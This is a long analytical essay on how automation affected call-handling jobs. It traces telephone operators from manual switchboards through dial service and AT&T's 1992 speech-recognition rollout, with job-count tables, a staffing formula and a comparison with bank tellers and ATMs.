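Dial service created some work directly, but little of it for young women. The technicians who maintained the switches were nearly all men. The extra clerks telephone companies hired were too few to affect a city's labour market. The study finds no increase in young women's employment in other telephone company jobs or at private switchboards in offices and hotels.

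Dialling also did not make other businesses grow by making telephone calls cheaper. Customers' rates generally rose at a cutover, and Feigenbaum and Gross calculate that dialling saved less than an hour and a half a year per business telephone. They also checked whether electricity or motor vehicles had arrived in the same places at the same time. This is unlikely, because the numbers of electricians, mechanics and truck drivers per head did not change after cutovers.

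#### The evidence for new work

The remaining explanation comes from the economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo. In their theory, automation makes a type of worker easier to hire, which gives employers a reason to invent new tasks for those workers, and this is a form of reinstatement.

The census does not record tasks, so Feigenbaum and Gross instead count a job as locally new when it is in an occupation that its industry had not employed in that city up to 1900. Their example is a doctor who hires a stenographer to take notes on patients, creating a new kind of worker with an old skill. Secretarial work was spreading to more industries in this way across the country. Five industries employed 63 per cent of secretarial workers in 1910 and 46 per cent in 1940.

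After cutovers, most of the growth in secretarial work came from industries that were new to it. This is the study's best evidence for reinstatement. Restaurant work, which paid less, grew more, but the test found no such pattern there. Feigenbaum and Gross suggest that their categories may be too broad to pick up new kinds of waitressing, such as at drugstore counters, or that restaurants may simply have wanted more of the same labour.

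They also raise the possibility that lawyers and doctors had wanted stenographers all along but could not compete with the telephone company for them. This would explain why the adjustment was so quick. However, this kind of reinstatement is more limited because it relies on unmet demand that employers already had. Such demand may not exist when a machine takes over a different job, or may not be big enough for a larger group of workers.

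#### Cities where the adjustment went worse

Some cities did worse than the average. Employment among young women fell after a cutover in cities where the early Depression was most severe, and the effect grew steadily with the depth of the local slump. Results were also worse in cities that depended heavily on manufacturing. Feigenbaum and Gross suspect that these cities, whose factories mostly employed men, had less reason to create office work for women.

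Both findings fit the idea that displaced workers need growing employers nearby. Even the average result comes from decades that were unusually good for office work. The share of working women outside farming who had white-collar jobs rose from about 20 per cent in 1900 to nearly 50 per cent in 1950. Comparing cities removes that national trend, but it cannot show how would-be operators would have fared without the trend. They could also take jobs from which many employers excluded Black women.

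### Following the operators themselves

To learn what happened to incumbent operators, Feigenbaum and Gross had to find the same women in the census ten years later. Historians usually link censuses by name, age and birthplace, which works badly for women because most changed their surname when they married. In the article's example, taken from *The Great Gatsby*, a Daisy Fay who operates a switchboard in 1920 and marries Tom Buchanan in 1922 would not appear under her maiden name in 1930, and a search might find a different Daisy Fay.

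Family historians had already linked many women's records from one census to the next. On FamilySearch, a public genealogy website, users build pages for their ancestors and attach census entries, marriage records and birth certificates. The researchers began with 96,183 operators in the 1920 census and 61,110 in the 1930 census. They found just over a third of these women on the website, and users had attached the next census entry for about half of those. The researchers could therefore follow 16,253 women from 1920 to 1930 and 11,220 from 1930 to 1940, a total of 27,473.

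That is about 17 per cent of the women the study started with. Women whose descendants enjoy genealogy are not a random sample, so the study gives extra weight to the kinds of women whom users linked less often. These weights rely on what the census recorded at the start of each decade, so they cannot fully correct for what happened later. Women who never had children have no descendants to add them to a family tree, so single women with long careers at the switchboard may still be too rare in the sample. But the chance of finding a woman did not depend on whether her city had a cutover, which matters more for the comparison.

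The study matches operators with women who had jobs and lived in the same census district, an area of roughly 1,000 residents. These neighbours were within five years of the operator's age and shared her race, marital status and other family characteristics. About three-quarters of operators had at least one match, and those operators had nearly five on average. The study then compares the gap between operators and their neighbours in cities that changed to dial during the decade with the gap in cities that did not.

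| Effect of a cutover on operators, ten years on (percentage points) | All ages | 16–20 | 21–25 | 26 and over |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Still an operator in the telephone industry | −8.1 | −5.0 | −8.3 | −12.0 |
| In another telephone industry job | +1.0 | +1.4 | +0.4 | +2.3 |
| An operator in another industry | +0.3 | +0.5 | +1.2 | +0.5 |
| Working at all | −3.6 | −2.8 | −3.2 | −7.5 |
| In a lower-paid occupation than before, if working | +10.1 | +6.2 | +18.6 | +6.1 |

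Ages are as of the start of the decade. The fall in employment is statistically clear for all ages together and for women aged 26 and over, but not for the younger groups individually. The shift into lower-paid occupations is clearest for women in their early twenties.

The fall was only 8 points, even though the machine removed most of the local jobs, because most operators would have left anyway. In cities without a cutover, operators were only 24 points more likely than their neighbours to be working at a switchboard ten years later, so the cutover removed about a third of the women who would have stayed. A woman who worked in 1920 and left to marry in 1923 did not lose a job when her exchange was automated in 1928, but she still counts in the average.

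The effect is easier to see among operators over 25. Ten years after a cutover, about 28 in every 100 were still operators, compared with about 40 had there been no cutover. Of the 12 who lost their place, around two had other jobs in the telephone industry and about seven were no longer working. That last estimate has a standard error of almost three, so the true number could be anywhere from about two to thirteen, but the main risk for this group was leaving work altogether.

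#### Pay and standing

Because the census did not record wages before 1940, the study scores each occupation by the median earnings of its female workers in 1940. In cities without a cutover, former operators who were still working after ten years were in occupations that scored about 8 per cent higher than their neighbours'. A cutover reduced this lead by 5.6 points, to a little over 2 per cent. The article's text describes a 5 per cent fall for the affected operators and an 8 per cent rise for their peers, but the coefficients in its table show that the affected operators still scored higher than their neighbours.

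So operators who kept working lost most of the premium their job had brought them. These scores probably understate the damage, because a woman who stayed in her occupation at a lower wage keeps the same score.

ETHW's *Telephone Operators*, an article on an engineering history website, gives a gentler and very common account, in which many operators moved to the switchboards of office buildings and others left to become wives or mothers. Both happened often, but they also happened in cities that still had manual service, so the effect of a cutover has to be measured against those cities. A cutover barely changed an operator's chance of working at a private switchboard and had no detectable effect on marriage among younger operators. Unmarried operators over 25 may have become more likely to marry, but the evidence is marginal.

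Incumbent operators in cities with a cutover were slightly more likely to have moved away ten years later, especially if they had been over 20 at the start. Even this small increase is surprising, because few people at the time expected women to relocate for a career.

#### Seventy-eight women, one year later

In a survey published in 1933 by the Women's Bureau of the US Department of Labor, Ethel Best asked what had happened to 78 displaced operators in two cities. According to Feigenbaum and Gross's summary, a year later the telephone company had re-employed 18 of them, some at exchanges in other cities. Another 33 had jobs elsewhere: ten in shops, eight in clerical work, seven at private switchboards, four in factories, and the rest in occupations such as waitressing, nursing and hairdressing.

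This leaves 27 women, more than a third, in neither group. Some may not have wanted another job. Many of the women had spent time unemployed, and many earned less afterwards. The survey covered only 78 women and had no comparison group, so it cannot isolate the effect of dial service. But it covers the first year, which the census misses. In that year, 25 of the 78 women returned to work at the telephone company or on private switchboards. The long-run census estimates suggest that such jobs played a smaller role, perhaps because women who returned to a switchboard later left, as other operators did.

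### How much could attrition do?

If so many operators left every year anyway, a telephone company might have avoided dismissing anyone. AT&T memoranda put turnover at up to 40 per cent a year. Suppose an exchange with 100 operators stops hiring when it begins preparing for dial service, and 40 per cent of the remaining staff leave each year:

- after one year, 100 × 0.6 = 60 remain
- after two years, 60 × 0.6 = 36 remain
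- after three years, 36 × 0.6 = about 22 remain

AT&T expected dial service to reduce the need for operators by 70 to 80 per cent, so this exchange would need between 20 and 30 afterwards. Attrition would achieve most of that reduction in two years, and the exchange could complete it in three with hardly any dismissals.

The calculation assumes that every operator is equally likely to leave, but the census links show that this was far from true. If 40 per cent left each year, fewer than one operator in 100 would remain after ten years. In cities without a cutover, about 24 in 100 operators of all ages remained, and 40 in 100 of those over 25. The figure for the older group implies that only about 9 per cent left each year, and at that rate a three-year hiring freeze would leave about 76 in 100 in place. The older operators' true rate of leaving may have been somewhat higher, since a few women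 probably left and came back between censuses.

High average turnover can therefore coexist with a stable core of staff. Suppose 60 of the 100 operators are recent recruits, of whom 60 per cent leave each year, and the other 40 are long-serving, of whom 10 per cent leave. Turnover in the first year is still 40 per cent. After three years without hiring, though, about four recruits and 29 long-serving women remain, 33 in all. If the exchange now needs 25, it has eight too many. Even if it dismisses all four recruits, it must also dismiss four of the long-serving women, who have the most to lose.

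Attrition was also difficult in practice, because an exchange had to connect every call by hand until the cutover and could not do this with a fifth of its staff. One solution was to fill the gaps with temporary workers, who would then lose their jobs instead of the permanent staff. *The Telephone Girls*, a 1925 newspaper report from Auckland, describes about 150 women at the central exchange in the week before it changed to automatic service. A substantial proportion were temporary, and the general feeling was that most of those would have to leave.

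A large network could also transfer operators between exchanges. Hansard's *Post Office Telephonists* records that the British Post Office employed 18,341 permanent telephonists at the end of 1931 and 17,404 a year later. Sir Kingsley Wood, the minister responsible, told Parliament he understood that other exchanges had generally absorbed the staff whom automatic working made redundant. He was defending his own department, but transfers and ordinary departures could plausibly account for a 5 per cent fall in a year. An operator in an American town with a single exchange could not transfer to another without moving.

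American operators became older on average during the 1930s, as one would expect if companies mostly stopped recruiting. According to census figures reported by Feigenbaum and Gross, the telephone industry employed about 108,000 young women as operators in 1930 and about 42,000 in 1940, a fall of roughly 60 per cent. The number of all other operators, most of them older women, rose from about 74,000 to 110,000. Long-distance and information services still needed operators, and companies preferred experienced staff for this more complicated work. The Depression probably contributed too, by giving women a reason to keep a job they might otherwise have left.

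Seniority thus protected many existing operators, which left fewer openings for girls seeking work. Other operators still lost their jobs. They were a "large enough group to be of public interest", according to Best, and telephone companies asked local businesses to help find them work.

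## What job counts show about automation when call volumes grow

Feigenbaum and Gross measured how many operators a city lost when it changed to dial, but the national number kept rising. The United States had about 190,000 operators in January 1920, two months after AT&T's first dial telephones went into service, and about 420,000 in 1970, when nearly every telephone had a dial. The occupation then shrank for 50 years, slowly at first and later very fast.

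### How many operators were there?

Published counts of telephone operators conflict, mainly because some include everyone who worked at a switchboard and others include only those employed by telephone companies. The Census Bureau's historical table of occupations is the best basis for a long series because it covers all industries from 1900 to 1970. Figures for how many operators worked for telephone companies and how many for other employers are less precise.

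| Year | All operators | Telephone companies | Private switchboards |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 1910 | 98,000 | – | – |
| 1920 | 190,000 | – | – |
| 1930 | 249,000 | 182,000–190,000 | 59,000–67,000 |
| 1940 | 214,000 | 152,000 | 62,000 |
| 1950 | 367,000–375,000 | over 220,000 | under 155,000 |
| 1960 | 372,000 | under 250,000 | over 122,000 |
| 1970 | 420,000 | – | – |
| 1982 | 283,000 | – | – |
| 2006 | 204,000 | 27,000 | 177,000 |
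| 2021 | about 74,000 | 550 | about 73,000 |

The company figures for 1930 and 1940 come from Feigenbaum and Gross. The 1950 figure, from History News Network's *A Reunion of Maine Switchboard Operators Recalls Old Era of Telecommunications*, is a minimum for the Bell System alone during that decade. The 1960 company figure comes from Price. For all four years, the last column is the census total minus the company figure. The 1982 total comes from the government's monthly household survey.

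By 2006 official statistics classified operators by what they did instead of who employed them. Telephone operators helped callers complete calls or find numbers, while switchboard operators routed calls within a business. The 2006 figures come from *Communications Equipment Operators*, a Bureau of Labor Statistics job guide. The Bureau's *Occupational Employment and Wages, May 2021* lists 3,870 telephone operators, only 550 of them in telecommunications. Daugherty, writing in 2021, reported an official count of 69,900 switchboard operators.

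Price's widely repeated figures, which fall from about 342,000 operators in mid-century to 40,000 in 1984, suggest an early collapse, but he probably combined different counts. His 1920 figure of 178,000 matches Daugherty's figure for women operators in all industries, and a count of women alone would give about 342,000 for 1950. His 1960 figure must cover a narrower group, because the census found 372,000 operators that year, almost the same number as in 1950.

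Price does not define the 40,000 figure. In the household survey, the number of operators fell from 394,000 in 1972 to 283,000 in 1982, or 3.3 per cent a year. At that rate there would have been about 265,000 in 1984. AT&T alone still had 18,000 long-distance operators in 1992. The company gave up its local telephone businesses in January 1984, so 40,000 may be the number of operators it kept.

The blog Conversable Economist treats the 342,000 as telephone company staff and adds about a million more at private switchboards, which would make one working woman in 13 an operator in 1950. The census total rules this out, because even if every operator had been a woman, only one working woman in 44 would have been an operator. The extra million may include receptionists and clerks who answered a small switchboard among other duties. ETHW's figure of more than 350,000 operators at AT&T in the late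 1940s also looks too high, because it would leave at most 25,000 for the independent telephone companies and every private switchboard in the country.

Mixing the counts also exaggerates the later fall. West Side Rag (2023) compares a peak of 420,000 operators with fewer than 4,000 in 2021, and a Census Bureau feature from 2010 makes a similar comparison. The peak includes operators at private switchboards, but the later figure does not. Counting switchboard operators in both years reduces the fall from 99 per cent to 82. The job did almost disappear inside the telephone companies, though.

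The series also gives a better idea of how fast the jobs were lost. In 2006, the country still had about half as many operators as at the 1970 census, 36 years earlier. Nearly two-thirds of the remaining jobs disappeared over about the next 15 years. In its job guide, the bureau had projected 16,000 telephone operators and 163,000 switchboard operators for 2016, but by 2021 each occupation had less than half its projected number.

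#### Asking employers and asking households

Recent counts depend heavily on whom the government asks. Employers reported 226,890 switchboard operators in 2002, according to *Occupational Employment and Wages, 2002*. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Employed full time* series, which is based on the household survey, shows 56,000 working full time. Part-time work explains only a little of the gap, because about one operator in five worked part time, which would still leave around 180,000 full-time operators in the employer count. Most of the rest probably arises because employers and workers use different titles for the same job. A hospital may list an employee as a switchboard operator when she calls herself a receptionist.

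Household survey figures for a small occupation also vary widely from year to year, because the survey includes so few of its members. In the same bureau's *Employed full time* series for women telephone operators, the number rose from 11,000 in 2021 to 25,000 in 2022, then fell to 6,000 in 2023. The fall coincided with ChatGPT's first full year, but it is weak evidence of displacement by AI in a series that had more than doubled the year before.

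### The arithmetic of volume and automation

An employer can automate most of its calls and still need as many people as before, if it receives enough extra calls. The number of jobs is:

L = V(1 − a)h

Here V is the number of customer contacts in a year, a is the share that machines complete without a person, and h is the staff time per remaining contact, as a fraction of one worker's year. Staff time has to include the time spent waiting for the next call.

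Suppose a call centre receives 1 million calls a year and each takes six minutes, for a total of 100,000 hours. If each agent spends 1,250 hours a year on calls, the centre needs 80 agents. If a machine then handles 60 per cent of the calls, the other 400,000 take 40,000 hours, and the centre needs 32 agents. If the machine's share stays at 60 per cent, call volume times handling time must rise 2.5-fold before the centre needs 80 agents again, because 1 / (1 − 0.6) = 2.5.

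Human agents would have 15 million minutes of work if they handled 2.5 million calls of six minutes each. But the machine will probably handle the easy calls and leave them the long ones. If the remaining calls average nine minutes, 1.67 million would create about the same amount of work.

The required growth rises steeply as automation approaches 100 per cent:

| Share automated | Growth in volume × handling time needed to keep jobs constant |
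|---:|---:|
| 20% | 1.25-fold |
| 40% | 1.67-fold |
| 60% | 2.5-fold |
| 80% | 5-fold |
| 90% | 10-fold |

If call volume is constant, raising the automated share from 80 to 90 per cent halves the number of jobs, just as raising it from zero to 50 per cent does. Steady technical progress can therefore produce a long period of job growth followed by a collapse. Suppose call volume grows by 5 per cent a year, the automated share rises from zero by three percentage points a year, and handling time stays the same. An occupation that starts with 100 workers has 114 after ten years, 106 after 20, 85 after 25 and 43 after 30. A forecaster who looked only at the job count in the first 20 years would have had little warning of the collapse.

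The formula is true by definition, so using it to predict anything requires knowing how its terms will change, and they often change together. Automation can make a service cheaper or quicker and so increase demand for it. The Bureau of Labor Statistics (1982) described this happening in office work. Clerical employment rose by about 85 per cent, to more than 18 million in 1980, although forecasters had expected computers to reduce it. The bureau explained that the volume of work had grown faster than computers removed jobs. Computers had also allowed managers to order reports and analyses that used to cost too much.

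### What removed the operators' remaining work

Telephone companies still needed operators for long-distance calls and enquiries, and offices, hotels and hospitals hired operators for their own switchboards. The number of operators at telephone companies had been falling since the mid-1950s, so the growth in the census total of operators between 1960 and 1970 must have come from these private switchboards.

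Direct long-distance dialling raised the share of calls that were automated. Customers in Englewood, New Jersey, could dial long-distance calls from 1951, and the service spread widely over the next decade. Employment in the telephone industry fell by almost 11 per cent between 1957 and 1963, although two recessions and the arrival of computers in its offices contributed to the fall.

Growth in calling offset much of the later automation. Long-distance calls increased by about 9 per cent a year in the decade to 1978, or about 2.4-fold overall. If operators had handled every long-distance call at the start of the decade, and the time they spent on each had stayed the same, the companies could have automated 58 per cent of calls by the end without cutting any jobs.

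In the 1970s, new electronic consoles reduced the time operators spent on each call. Callers dialled collect and credit card calls themselves, and an operator came on the line only briefly. An operator with a console could handle about 25 per cent more calls, so each call took about 20 per cent less of the operator's time. Other machines answered calls to disconnected numbers and told callers the new ones, which eliminated the work of a small group of operators.

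Computers changed directory enquiries more gradually. By 2006 an automated system asked callers for the name, and for many calls an operator listened to a recording of the answer and typed it in. The system then gave the number and sometimes connected the call. These calls still needed an operator, but she no longer spoke to the customer, so each one took less of her time.

Mobile phones and the internet reduced the number of calls that might need an operator. People with mobile phones made fewer collect calls and seldom used pay phones or hotel room phones, and people could look up numbers online. *Communications Equipment Operators* lists these changes alongside voice recognition, the concentration of operators in fewer offices and the movement of their jobs abroad. In January 2023, AT&T stopped letting its digital landline customers reach an operator by dialling 0 or directory assistance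 by dialling 411.

Job counts don't show how many of the losses came from each of these causes. The number of operators falls by the same amount whether machines connect collect calls or people stop making them. Only connecting the calls by machine automates the operator's task, so attributing the whole decline since 2000 to voice recognition overestimates what the machines could do.

Job counts also don't show whether the remaining jobs are as good. In May 2006 the median telephone operator earned $16.41 an hour, while the median switchboard operator earned $10.88, a third less. Some telephone company operators also had their pay set by union contracts. If a telephone company had cut 1,000 operators that year while hospitals and hotels hired 1,000 switchboard operators, the total would have stayed the same, but the new jobs would typically have paid much less.

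### Customer service representatives up to 2022

American companies adopted phone menus in the 1980s and 1990s, and customers soon began to check accounts and track orders on websites. No consistent official count of customer service representatives covers the whole period, because government statistics did not treat them as a single occupation until around 2000. The Bureau of Labor Statistics counted about 1.9 million in 2002 and close to 3 million in 2022, including people who work outside call centres.

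The number of representatives grew by roughly half in 20 years, much faster than total employment, while customers did more and more for themselves. The formula shows why this is weak evidence that self-service replaces few workers, although people sometimes cite it as such. Suppose, for illustration, that machines completed 50 per cent of contacts in 2002 and 75 per cent in 2022. That change alone would have halved the number of jobs. For jobs to grow by half instead, volume times handling time would have had to triple.

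A tripling is possible because online shopping and mobile phone accounts gave customers new reasons to contact companies, and the remaining calls may have become longer. But no official statistics record how many contacts American companies receive or what share machines complete, so nobody can check the calculation for the whole country. Job counts since 2002 are therefore not enough to determine how many representatives self-service has replaced.

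Some of the growth may also have come from work moving between occupations. When a bank or a utility closes local counters and opens a call centre, the number of clerks falls and the number of representatives rises, even if customers make no more enquiries. On a smaller scale, many switchboard and telephone operators moved into clerical jobs such as customer service representative, where their experience was useful. When this happens, the count of representatives rises partly because automation has removed jobs elsewhere.

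### Bank tellers and cash machines

The economist James Bessen made bank tellers the best-known example of a job that survived automation. Cash machines took over withdrawals and many deposits, and the average urban branch went from about 20 tellers in 1988 to 13 in 2004. Branches became cheaper to run, so banks opened more, and the number in urban areas rose by 43 per cent. Tellers also spent more of their time helping customers with other needs, such as loans and credit cards.

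In this case, the number of branches plays the part of volume, and tellers per branch reflects both automation and handling time. Multiplying the two changes gives:

(13 / 20) × 1.43 = 0.93

On these figures, urban branches had about 7 per cent fewer tellers in total in 2004 than in 1988, with new branches making up for most of the loss. This is a worse result than in the usual account, in which new branches more than replaced the lost jobs. Bessen's broader point still holds, because national teller employment did not fall as people might have expected when the machines arrived.

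It is less clear that cash machines caused the new branches. During the same years, federal and state governments relaxed their limits on where banks could open branches, and banks were competing for customers in growing suburbs. Some of the new branches would probably have opened without cash machines. If so, hiring at those branches offset the jobs that cash machines removed, but the machines did not cause that hiring.

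The number of bank tellers grew much more slowly between 1980 and 2008 than in the previous two decades. The census found about 135,000 tellers in 1960 and 253,000 in 1970, a growth rate of 6.5 per cent a year. Growth continued at about that pace in the 1970s, when the number of women tellers rose from 229,000 to 431,000. Including men, there were around 465,000 tellers in 1980. By 2008 there were about 600,000, an increase of less than 1 per cent a year.

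Cash machines spread widely during those decades of slower growth, and they may have prevented a great many teller jobs from being created even while the number of tellers was still rising. The job counts can't show how many. Growth would have slowed somewhat anyway, since at the earlier rate the country would have had an absurd 2.7 million tellers by 2008.

Between 2008 and 2022, the number of bank tellers fell by 40 per cent, to roughly 360,000. Customers increasingly paid bills and deposited cheques by phone, and each branch needed fewer tellers. Banks also began closing branches, whereas opening new ones had earlier protected teller jobs.

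Teller employment peaked almost 40 years after the first American cash machine opened in 1969, and telephone operator employment peaked about 50 years after AT&T's first dial telephones. In both occupations, employment fell most steeply only when another technology gave people less reason to call the operator or visit the branch.

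## What phone menus and speech recognition did to call-handling jobs

National job counts can't separate the effect of phone menus from everything else that changed the number of calls. Company announcements and engineers' reports are better evidence of that effect, although many come from firms that built or sold the machines. The speed of change varied widely between companies. AT&T cut thousands of long-distance operators within three years of announcing that a machine would take over their calls, while most American phone menus still relied on keypresses more than a decade later.

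### From keypresses to spoken words

Each key on a touch-tone telephone sends its own pair of tones down the line. Interactive voice response (IVR) equipment identifies the pair and replies with recorded phrases, or with computer-generated speech if there are too many possible answers to record. *Speech and Language Processing for Next-Millennium Communications Services* (Cox, Kamm and colleagues, 2000), a survey by AT&T researchers, recommends offering no more than about five options at a time. This limits what a menu can do, because a caller choosing from five options at each step would need seven steps to pick out one of 20,000 shares.

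Keypress menus also excluded many callers. More than 80 per cent of Japanese telephones had rotary dials in 1981, according to *Applications of Voice-Processing Technology in Telecommunications*, by the AT&T engineer Wilpon (1994). In 2000, Cox and colleagues estimated that about a quarter of customers still had no touch-tone telephone or had trouble keying in an account number, and so had to wait for an agent.

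Speech recognition offered a way round both problems. *Applications of Speech Recognition in the Area of Telecommunications* (Rabiner) describes the basic method, in which the system measures the changing mix of frequencies in the caller's voice, compares it with a stored model of each word in its vocabulary, and picks the best match. This is much easier with a few words that sound different from one another. Strings of digits are harder because one mistake makes the whole number wrong. *Experience with speech recognition in automating telephone operator functions* (Yashchin and Ortel, 1991) reports that a system at NYNEX, the regional telephone company for New York and New England, recognised 85 per cent of individual digits but only 49 per cent of complete strings.

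In AT&T's early trials, about 20 per cent of responses included background noise or extra words, such as "I want to make a collect call please". In 1990 the company developed wordspotting, which picks out the useful word, in this example "collect", from the rest of the sentence.

Simpler services were already running by then. Moshier describes a machine that let 4,000 Illinois state employees dial long-distance calls by voice from April 1978. In 1981 the Japanese telephone company NTT introduced Anser, which gave bank customers their balances in response to spoken digits and six control words. By the early 1990s Anser handled 360 million calls a year for more than 600 banks, though only about a quarter of customers chose to speak to it. AT&T launched a speech service for banking and airline reservations in 1986, according to AT&T Archives (2013).

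In 1989 Ameritech, a regional telephone company in the Midwest, automated one small part of an operator's job. Operators had always asked the person answering a collect call whether they would pay for it. Ameritech began using a machine to ask the question and recognise a yes or a no.

### How AT&T replaced operators with a five-command system

On 3 March 1992, AT&T announced that speech recognition would replace between 3,000 and 6,000 of its 18,000 long-distance operators by the end of 1994. The technology would take over collect calls, calls charged to a calling card or to a third telephone number, and person-to-person calls, in which the caller asked for a particular person. According to USA Today's *Decisionline* (1992), AT&T said only 5 per cent of callers still used an operator to place a call.

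The system had to recognise the names of the four types of call and the word "operator". The Christian Science Monitor's *AT&T Operators Try to Pull Plug On Technology* describes how a collect call would work. The caller dialled 0 and the number, and said "collect" when the system asked for the type of call. The system recorded the caller's name, rang the other person, played the name and asked whether they would pay. If they said yes, it connected the call. A human operator came on the line if the caller asked for one or said something the system could not recognise.

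AT&T had tested the system for several months in 1991 in the Dallas–Fort Worth area. The company told the Los Angeles Times, in *AT&T Will Cut Up to a Third of Its Operators*, that four out of five people who used it there rated it good or excellent. That figure may leave out callers who immediately asked for an operator. Lauren Weinstein, a telecommunications consultant, warned that the system would confuse people once it left the test area. For example, he said, if someone answered "I don't know" when asked to pay, the machine might take that as "no" and hang up. This could happen because wordspotting searches for a key word inside a longer phrase, and "know" sounds like "no".

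AT&T planned to start in Jacksonville, Florida, and Seattle in June 1992 and to cover the whole country by early 1994. Tech Monitor reported that the company would close 31 offices in 21 states and also cut 200 to 400 management jobs. The Los Angeles Times reported that AT&T would close 21 of its 31 offices, but this is probably an error, since the company later planned to close 40.

AT&T hoped to find new positions for everyone affected and had identified eight kinds of suitable jobs that it expected to open up by 1994. It promised workers it could not place retraining, help finding work elsewhere, and up to 104 weeks of severance pay, depending on seniority.

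The Communications Workers of America (CWA), AT&T's largest union, made the jobs a priority in that year's contract talks. Its president, Morton Bahr, accused AT&T of pressing ahead before it had finished testing to frighten the union just before negotiations. Wilpon gives some support to the complaint about testing, since he lists Jacksonville and Seattle among the trial sites of 1991 and 1992, whereas AT&T had presented them as the first stage of the national rollout.

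The CWA also took its case to the public. On Mother's Day, Lois Grimes, an operator and local union president in Pittsburgh, thanked callers for using "AT&T and a live operator". The union pointed to operators in Indiana and California who had recently given first-aid instructions to the parents of choking babies. Gerald Hines, who managed AT&T's operator services, replied that people in an emergency were far more likely to call 911 or their local operator, and that anyone who dialled 00 would still reach a person.

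AT&T was planning to finish in two years, although its change to dial telephones had taken nearly 60. This time it did not have to replace customers' telephones, reprint directories or rebuild exchanges. A patent, *Automation of telephone operator assistance calls* (1993), describes an automated position that exchanges the same messages with the switch as an operator's position does, so a telephone company can replace an operator with a machine without changing the switch. Callers still dialled 0, and those who disliked the machine could ask for a person.

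AT&T began studying the idea in 1985, about nine years before nationwide service was planned to begin, and held its first trials in 1986 and 1987.

### What happened to the operators

AT&T made the job cuts on schedule. *Disconnected*, a 1998 book by the journalist Barbara Rudolph about people who lost their jobs at AT&T, follows Maggie Starley, an operator who was 42 when the company closed its centre in Binghamton, New York, in 1994. She was one of 5,500 people who lost their jobs that year as AT&T introduced the new technology and closed operator centres, according to *Coping With the "Post-Loyalty" Corporate World*, a review of the book by the union CWA.

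The number of offices AT&T planned to close also grew. In August 1993 the Portland Press Herald reported that the company would cut 66 operators' jobs in South Portland, Maine, starting the following spring. The office was by then one of 40 due to close by early 1995.

| AT&T's forecast in March 1992 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 3,000 to 6,000 fewer operators by December 1994 | About 5,500 job losses in 1994 alone |
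| 31 offices to close | 40 closures planned by August 1993 |
| Nationwide service by early 1994 | More than 1 billion automated calls a year by the end of 1993, by AT&T's own estimate |
| New positions, the company hoped, for everyone affected | No published total, but Starley waited until 1996 for a temporary job |

AT&T predicted the date correctly and, if anything, underestimated the number of jobs lost. But unlike most forecasters, it had already tested the machine and could decide how many people to dismiss, so its accuracy is weak evidence of how well an outsider could predict job losses across an industry.

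Speech recognition also may not have caused all 5,500 job losses. *The United States* (Keefe and Batt, 1997) describes several other changes that reduced the need for operators, including equipment that let customers dial credit card calls directly. AT&T had also been shrinking since it gave up its local telephone companies in 1984.

According to CWA's *National Operator Conference Takes on Challenges of Change*, the number of unionised operators at all telephone companies fell from 110,000 before the 1984 break-up to 43,755 in December 1994 and 24,314 in late 2000. It fell by about 8 per cent a year in the first period and nearly 10 per cent a year in the second. The 5,500 jobs at AT&T were only about a twelfth of those lost by the end of 1994. Operators' jobs were already disappearing quickly before AT&T installed its system, and they disappeared only slightly faster afterwards.

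The union, CWA, later wrote in *operators still a human voice in changing telecom world* that voice recognition had "decimated operator ranks". But its totals include every cause of decline, leave out non-union companies, and give no separate figure for AT&T in the late 1990s. One later cut at AT&T had a different cause. In December 1999 the company announced that it would replace its free directory service for toll-free numbers with listings on its website. This displaced 900 operators in four states, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Changin' Times*.

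#### How much money did AT&T save?

Each new estimate of the savings was larger than the last. In 1994 Wilpon valued the automation of operator services at well over $100 million a year. In 2000 Cox, Wilpon and colleagues reported that AT&T was saving more than $300 million a year. In *Spoken Language Communication with Machines*, Pieraccini and Lubensky (2005) put the figure at more than $600 million, citing the paper by Cox and colleagues, which had given half that amount. The first two estimates came from AT&T staff, and the third from researchers at IBM, which also sold speech systems.

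Even $300 million is hard to explain by wages alone. Unionised AT&T workers earned about $26,000 a year on average in 1991, according to a survey by Keefe and Batt. At that rate, 6,000 operators would have earned $156 million a year. Benefits, managers and office space would account for some of the difference. Some of the estimated savings may also have come from not hiring the extra operators AT&T would otherwise have needed as the number of calls grew.

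Cox and colleagues report 1.3 billion "recognition attempts" a year, which Pieraccini and Lubensky restated as more than a billion calls. But an automated collect call involves at least two attempts, one to recognize the type of call and one to recognize whether the charge is accepted. If every call took two, the system was handling about 650 million calls a year.

### Why other companies moved more slowly

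In 2005, 13 years after AT&T began rolling out speech recognition, only about 5 per cent of American interactive voice response (IVR) ports had it, according to Pieraccini and Lubensky. A port handles one call at a time, so this figure is a share of call capacity, not of companies.

Several large firms had shown by then that the technology could handle other simple requests. The parcel company UPS let callers speak their tracking numbers. The investment company Fidelity designed its system for an average of 250,000 calls a day. In 2003 the telephone company SBC began putting speech recognition in front of customer service centres with 10,000 agents, according to Opus Research's *cat scanxvii undoing judge greene's legacy* (2006). Some of these systems mainly directed callers to the right agent, so they did not necessarily replace anyone.

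Pieraccini and Lubensky explain why most companies hesitated to adopt speech recognition. Replacing a person with a machine produced an obvious saving, but many companies already had touch-tone menus handling the easiest calls, so speech recognition could recover its cost only through the additional calls it completed. It was also expensive to install and difficult to connect to a company's other computers, and some ambitious early systems had failed. Designers had to write the questions and anticipate the answers separately for each company.

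AT&T could spread such costs over hundreds of millions of nearly identical calls. A firm with 50,000 calls a year had to design its own system and gained far less from it, just as a small town had gained less than a city from an automatic exchange.

### From containment rate to staff time

A company that contains 30 per cent of its calls in a phone menu does not save 30 per cent of its agents' work. Some of the contained callers ring back, and the calls that reach agents are often the long ones. The remaining work, as a share of the original, is:

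staff work = (1 − c + cb) × (1 + g)

Here c is the containment rate, b is the share of contained callers who call back and reach a person, and g is the change in the average length of the calls that agents handle.

Suppose, for illustration, that a company receives 1,000 calls and every one used to go to an agent:

- the menu contains 300 calls, which leaves 700
- 60 of those 300 callers ring back and reach an agent, which makes 760
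- each remaining call runs 15 per cent longer, so the 760 take as much time as 874 did before

Staff work falls by about 13 per cent. Without the longer calls, it would fall by 24 per cent even with the repeat calls, so the longer calls account for most of the shortfall in savings. If the remaining calls ran about 32 per cent longer, the company would save no staff time.

A menu can also save work on calls that an agent still has to finish. AT&T's credit card business used speech recognition to collect account numbers on about 60 million calls in 1999. Even if agents still had to finish every call, saving them an assumed 20 seconds on each would have freed about 333,000 hours, which is the yearly work of roughly 270 agents who each spend 1,250 hours on calls.

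#### Who measured the published rates?

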